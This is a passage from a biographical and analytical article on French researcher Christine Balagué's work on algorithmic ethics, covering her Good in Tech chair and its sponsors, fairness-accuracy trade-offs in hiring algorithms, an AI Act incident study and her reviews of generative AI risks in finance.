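She also criticised what she called technologies of good behaviour for encouraging the idea that all would be well if individuals ate better or drove more responsibly, which distracts attention from system-wide solutions. This criticism develops her 2016 point about solutionism. It is in some tension with her other work at the time, because her research chair was studying how people make connected devices part of daily life, with funding from companies that sold them.

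The slides contain a similar tension over transparency. Balagué warned that partial disclosure can mislead by omitting context, and that the ideal of transparency can serve deregulation by leaving discipline to the market. Yet she was helping to run a platform that measured transparency, and the same criticism would apply to a rating agency that relied on investors and reputation. The two positions are compatible if disclosure supports a regulator instead of replacing one, which is how she had described the role of the expert auditors in 2016.

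In I'MTech's *Ethical algorithms in health*, Balagué returned to the danger of excessive trust in algorithms. Researchers had built a model of how a virus such as Ebola spreads, and it seemed to work. She asked whether the World Health Organization could shut down its costly network of local doctors and epidemiologists, even though nobody could explain the model's predictions.

### When and why she turned to ethics

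The entries in the Institut Louis Bachelier list can be roughly counted by year. The list includes talks as well as publications, and a few entries are hard to classify.

| Year | Dated entries | Mainly about the ethics of algorithms, AI or data |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8 | 0 |
| 2016 | 21 | 1 |
| 2017 | 25 | 9 |
| 2018 | 13 | 9 |

Her policy work is the most likely reason for the change. It came first, and the 2016 text shares its central principle and two of its remedies with the Council's report. She had also joined Cerna by then, which put her in regular contact with computer scientists working on the same problems. This is an inference from dates and content, not her own account. Her interest in digital rights was older, going back at least to her campaigning in 2009.

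Her marketing research explains the timing less well, because she had been analysing and modelling consumer behaviour since at least 2002 without treating it as an ethical problem. That background did help her see what was at stake, and several of her 2016 examples, such as product recommendations and the selection of posts on Facebook, are marketing tools. Health research is also an unlikely starting point, because her health talks in 2016 were mostly about what social networks and connected devices could do for patients, although some touched on ethics. Health became her main example a year later.

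Some of the jump in 2017 probably reflects the demand for speakers created by CNIL's national debate. As a former vice-president of the Council and a member of Cerna, Balagué was an obvious person to invite. Nearly all of her ethics entries for 2017 and 2018 are talks, panels or articles for general readers. Her empirical studies from those two years were still about online communities and idea contests.

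## The Good in Tech chair and her work on responsible AI since 2019

Before 2019, Balagué had mostly given talks on the ethics of algorithms. Good in Tech, the research chair she launched on 12 September 2019, supported studies of the subject. Three schools of Institut Mines-Télécom set up the chair with Sciences Po, a Paris social sciences university, and the Fondation du Risque, which hosts research on risk.

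### The chair and its sponsors

Balagué directed the chair with Marie-Laure Salles-Djelic, dean of Sciences Po's School of Management and Innovation. At the launch, IMT announced five sponsors but named six:

- AG2R La Mondiale, an insurer
- Afnor, the French standards body
- CGI, an IT services company
- Danone, the food manufacturer
- FaberNovel, an innovation consultancy
- Sycomore AM, an asset manager

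Balagué did not mention AG2R when she listed the chair's partners in *Good in Tech*, an I'MTech interview. She said the companies gave the researchers access to their data, supplied use cases and helped them understand the economic problems businesses face.

The programme had four research areas. The first was how to measure responsible digital innovation, which means designing digital products in a way that anticipates, measures and reduces their social and environmental harms. The second was how to make technology responsible "by design", for example by making algorithms easier to explain. The third was possible digital futures, which the chair planned to debate with students and the public. The last was governance, including whether companies, national governments or Europe should set the rules.

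The researchers planned to find out what makes users trust a technology by using structural equation modelling, which Balagué had already applied to owners of connected devices. According to Institut Louis Bachelier's *Good In Tech*, the work on governance also started from the idea that people accept responsible technologies more readily, which makes markets grow. Consumer acceptance had been a theme of her previous chair, and it now served as a commercial argument for ethics.

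According to the same programme page, the chair ran from 27 May 2019 to 31 March 2025. The page lists Dominique Cardon, a sociologist at Sciences Po, alongside Balagué, and only two companies, CGI and the data consultancy Artefact. Good in Tech has since continued as a research network. Balagué's Carnegie page, *Christine Balagué*, lists the network's subjects as AI ethics, online disinformation and corporate digital responsibility.

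### "Tech for good" and "good in tech"

The chair's name comes from a distinction Balagué explained in I'MTech's *Innovation in health*. "Tech for good" means developing systems that benefit society, such as software that helps detect rare diseases, while "good in tech" concerns the side effects of the system itself. Balagué argued that even an innovation meant to do good can be biased or harmful, so its makers should measure its negative effects as well as its benefits.

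This is a useful correction, because a medical tool can work well on average and still fail one group of patients. But the distinction does not settle what to do when the two aims conflict. If a tool helps every group but helps one more than the others, withholding it until the gap closes would leave every group worse off.

Balagué wanted companies to report such effects as part of corporate social responsibility (CSR), the policies through which they account for their social and environmental impact. She pointed out that CSR policies contained few indicators on digital innovation, although every sector was developing AI or connected objects. The chair would design these indicators and a way to measure them. The indicators would cover the data a system learns from, the structure of its model, its interface, the energy its algorithms use and the production chain of connected objects.

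Some of these are much easier to report than others. Electricity use has an agreed unit, but discrimination has several competing measures, and a company that chooses its own will probably choose one that makes it look good. An outside body would have to set the measure and check the figures, a role similar to the one Balagué had given rating agencies and auditors in 2016.

In health, her main concern was explainability, the degree to which people who use a system, or are affected by its output, can be told why it produced that output. She gave the example of two French start-ups, Aiintense, which develops decision support for intensive care, and BrainTale, which measures brain lesions. Both use deep learning, whose results are hard to explain, and Balagué said this hindered their adoption by intensive care units. With Nesma Houmani of Télécom SudParis, she was also studying algorithms that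 analyse electroencephalograms, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their interviews suggested that designers often had little interest in explaining their algorithms to users.

But explanations do not guarantee fairness. A 2019 study in *Science*, mentioned in I'MTech's article, examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A doctor who was told that a patient scored low because of few past hospital visits would probably have found that reasonable. The bias became visible only when researchers compared groups.

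### Does fairness reduce performance?

In the same article, Balagué said that "taking into account ethical criteria does not reduce the performance of algorithms". Her best-documented attempt to show this is a study of recommender systems, which predict what each customer will like and rank products accordingly. She and El Mehdi Rochd presented it at a marketing conference in 2019. Using data from the entertainment industry, they measured the fairness of existing methods and proposed a new one, which they said was fairer without reducing performance.

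The abstract in the Institut Louis Bachelier list gives no figures and does not specify the measure of fairness. Fairness could mean that different groups of customers get equally good suggestions, or that different producers get a fair share of attention. Still, the result is plausible. Suppose a system predicts that a viewer will give one film 4.21 out of 5 and a film from a little-known studio 4.20. Swapping them would barely affect the quality of the recommendation, though it would make it noticeably worse if the second film's predicted score were 3.5.

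As a general rule, though, Balagué's claim is wrong. Let F be all the models a designer could choose from and G the ones that meet a fairness condition. Since every model in G is also in F, the most accurate model in G can at best match the most accurate model in F. How much accuracy a designer loses depends on the fairness condition and on what counts as accurate.

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would do well in the job. A perfect algorithm selects those 80 people. The company then asks for equal numbers of men and women, so the algorithm selects 40 of each.

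| Measure of fairness | Perfect algorithm (men / women) | Equal numbers (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: the same share of each group is selected | 50% / 30% | 40% / 40% |
| Equal opportunity: the same share of good candidates is selected | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| Predictive rate parity: the same share of those selected do well | 100% / 100% | 100% / 75% |

The change achieves statistical parity but breaks the other two conditions. The company now rejects ten good men and hires ten women who do badly, and these 20 errors among 200 applicants lower accuracy from 100% to 90%. Equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy in this example. Real algorithms make mistakes, which creates more conflicts. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that three common fairness conditions for risk scores cannot all hold unless the groups have the same success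 rate or prediction is perfect.

But the company may not actually lose accuracy. Suppose "doing well" means a good rating from a manager, and managers underrate ten women who are good at the job. If those are the ten extra women the company hires, its only real errors are the ten good men it rejects. The supposedly perfect algorithm also made ten errors, by rejecting those women. The American health software had a similar flaw, because it predicted costs accurately when the goal was to find sick people.

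Balagué's claim is therefore reasonable for some systems, particularly where the original target was biased or many options are almost equally good. Her later work is more cautious. *De l’éthique de l’IA à la future régulation de l’IA act*, a set of slides from 2022 or later, includes the trade-off between performance and fairness among the criticisms of technical fixes.

She also argued that responsible products sell better, and blamed the slow growth of connected health devices in Europe on consumers' unease about how their data is used. Price or lack of interest could also explain the slow growth. Researchers could test her claim by offering similar products with different data policies and seeing which ones people buy.

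### The AI Act and 567 incidents

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI and impose strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, including recruitment. Mercadal, John-Mathews and Balagué (2021), in *Confronter la proposition de réglementation européenne aux incidents éthiques de l’IA*, compared the proposal with 567 ethical incidents from 2010 to 2021. They combined cases collected by Charles Pownall with those in the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, a public register, and added variables to help analyse the text. They wanted to find out whether the proposal fitted what companies and other users of AI actually did, and how it could be improved.

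This kind of comparison can reveal harms that a law leaves out. For example, the proposal's strict duties applied to a biased recruitment tool, but its high-risk list did not include a social network's selection of posts, one of Balagué's examples in 2016.

It is less useful for deciding which harms are most common. Incident databases depend heavily on press reports, and people rejected by software seldom learn why or tell a journalist. Incident counts also need to be compared with how often people use each kind of system. The period ended before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the cases could offer little guidance on the general-purpose models that legislators later added to the Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but according to a May 2026 headline in *ethics trust regulation*, from the French AI news site ActuIA, Europe is delaying the high-risk obligations for recruitment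 tools to December 2027.

### "Reality" and "world" in recruitment

Balagué's most ambitious work on fairness is a theoretical paper she published with Jean-Marie John-Mathews and Cardon in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2022. They treated a recruitment algorithm as a "reality test", the French sociologist Luc Boltanski's term for an occasion, such as a competition or job interview, on which society judges people's qualities.

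For Boltanski, "reality" is the social order that institutions keep stable through shared categories, such as sex, diplomas and job titles. The "world" is everything that happens, including what these categories miss. A CV records that a woman left a job after six months, which is part of reality. It leaves out that she left to care for her father and learned to run a household budget while doing so, which belongs to the world.

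People can criticise a recruitment algorithm in two ways. "Realist" critics accept the categories used to group people and compare results between them, as with Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which turned out to disadvantage women. "Radical" critics reject the categories as too crude to judge a person by.

Engineers usually answer realist criticism with what the paper calls realist corrections. They can change the examples the algorithm learns from, add a fairness condition while it learns, or afterwards adjust the scores that applicants need. But a company could equalise the selection of men and women by hiring more women from privileged families, which would widen the gap among women. Correcting for sex and race separately may also miss discrimination specific to Black women. None of these corrections addresses the causes of inequality outside the data.

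"Radical responses" change the data instead. The company collects thousands of small traces of applicants' behaviour, such as facial expressions in a video interview, purchases and social media posts, rather than describing applicants by a few categories. The hope is that richer data will let the company treat people as individuals. The paper cites some evidence from lending, a 2019 study by Tian Lu and colleagues in which adding phone use and movement data to credit assessments improved fairness towards poorer and less educated applicants. This finding also counts against Balagué's sweeping remark in the health interview that more automated data processing creates more inequality.

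The paper objects that such a system only seems to capture the world. Somebody still chose the data and the goal, and the algorithm builds categories from them that may have no names. An applicant can dispute a rule about diplomas much more easily than a pattern across thousands of clicks.

Boltanski distinguishes two ways that people who run such tests keep their power. In "simple domination", they correct the faults that critics find and defend the test. In "complex" or "managerial" domination, experts keep changing the test itself, so critics never have a fixed test to criticize. The three authors argued that fairness correction was moving towards the second. If applicants complain that degrees are a poor measure of talent, the company adds video data, and if they complain about the video, it adds something else. Each change appears to address the complaint, but applicants lose the ability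 to check the result.

The argument is convincing on explanations but overstated on checking for discrimination. An auditor who knows which applicants are women can detect a gap in selection rates without understanding the inputs. Opaque data make it harder to find the cause of the gap and to give a rejected applicant a reason.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a "critical space" in which users, data scientists, ethicists and others examine an algorithm together. In its example, an algorithm uses interview videos and purchases to predict who will get good evaluations two years after being hired.

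1. The group asks what a "good" candidate is and who decided.
2. It alters the inputs, for instance an applicant's purchases, and watches whether the decision changes.
3. It repeats this until patterns appear. It might find that the algorithm favours people who smile, although smiling candidates who buy on impulse turn out to be bad employees.
4. It finds out who these people are, if necessary through a survey, and debates whether the new category is an acceptable basis for hiring.

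The last step matters most, because a category can predict well and still be an unjust reason to reject someone. But the company would have evaluations only for people it hired, so the group could not tell how many good candidates the algorithm had rejected. The paper also leaves open who could force the company to act on the group's conclusions. The authors called their approach mainly speculative and said they were building an "AI Autopsy Platform" for examining systems after ethical incidents.

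In her slides, Balagué reported interviews with 20 designers of recruitment algorithms, which suggest that practice was less advanced than the theory. The designers mostly removed variables such as age, sex, nationality and neighbourhood. None of the solutions they described involved fairness metrics, rethinking the categories or explaining the results. They also disagreed about responsibility. Some thought the designer should restrain the algorithm because recruiters have unconscious biases, others left it to the recruiter, and some considered the algorithm itself ethical. The study covers only 20 designers, all describing their own work, so it cannot establish how common these practices are. However, it gives a more concrete reason for outside checks than the paper's theory does, since an applicant could face a system for which nobody accepts responsibility.

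### Company money and criticism

The 2022 paper acknowledges support from the Good in Tech chair. The paper's warning could apply to the chair too, because companies can absorb criticism by funding it. A sponsor might help choose the indicators, score well on them and treat the matter as closed. In the launch interview, Balagué said that responsibility must not slow down innovation. She also said the chair would study whether responsible design inside companies could work better than international regulation, a conclusion many companies would welcome.

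The risk is clearest in a report on digital advertising by Marion Seigneurin, Balagué and Kevin Mellet. They interviewed about twenty people, chosen for their involvement in responsible advertising, from agencies, advertising technology companies, platforms, self-regulatory bodies, associations and research. The abstract presents the industry's self-regulation as a way to give existing initiatives a leading role. Researchers who start from the most responsible companies will find good practices but learn less about companies that do not want to change.

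There is also a good case for the funding. Outsiders can rarely see how companies use algorithms, and the sponsors offered data and real examples. None of the six original sponsors was a leading AI developer. Two were well placed to use indicators, since Afnor writes standards and Sycomore chooses which companies to invest in. The chair's main stated aim was to publish in scientific journals, where reviewers outside the companies would judge the work. The 2022 paper also does not flatter business.

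However, that paper criticises an industry in general, which does little harm to a sponsor. A critical study of a sponsor's own system, or a published contract that prevents sponsors from blocking results, would be better evidence of independence. The funding seems more likely to have influenced the chair's choice of research questions than its results, and there is no sign that a sponsor interfered with a finding.

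### National committees and Carnegie

Balagué has also advised public bodies. Her Risk.net page lists the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises France's armed forces ministry, and a commission at the national health authority (Haute Autorité de santé) on the impact of the authority's recommendations. According to her Carnegie page, she also joined the expert group on online disinformation at Arcom, the French media regulator. In 2024 she worked on misinformation as a non-resident fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank.

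In keeping with her argument about access to platforms, Balagué belonged to a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory that was preparing an independent body to support research on them. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, including some of the evidence that France's National Digital Council found lacking in 2016.

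### Finance and generative AI, 2025–2026

Balagué's recent publications are about risks to companies as much as to the public. In *Comment limiter les risques de l'intelligence artificielle en finance ?* (2025), she cited World Economic Forum figures showing that financial firms spent $35 billion on AI in 2023. She argued that researchers had written more about the benefits of this than about the problems it could cause, and focused on the risks and how to limit them.

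The article behind her Risk.net author page is about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Risk.net's topic page, *Generative AI*, lists it among items from 2026. Haidar and Balagué, in *Managing the risks of generative AI*, reviewed 76 peer-reviewed articles and counted which keywords appeared together. From the clusters they derived five sources of risk:

- a company that is not ready for the technology
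- inexperienced people handling its risks
- "shadow" use outside official control
- unethical uses
- "innovation drift"

They linked these to 36 specific risks, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and to six business functions, from strategy to legal compliance. They sorted the results into the four categories of operational risk that banks use under the Basel II rules. This gives risk managers a checklist in familiar terms, but it does not rank the dangers, because researchers may write often about a minor problem and seldom about a new and serious one.

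Haidar and Balagué listed "loss of control", one of the 36 risks, as a management risk, beside concerns about customers' well-being. In debates about AI safety, the phrase often means that humanity could lose the ability to direct or stop very capable systems, but their listing does not show a position on that risk. Balagué's published work on generative AI concerns its use by organisations, and she has not taken a documented position on whether such systems could threaten humanity.
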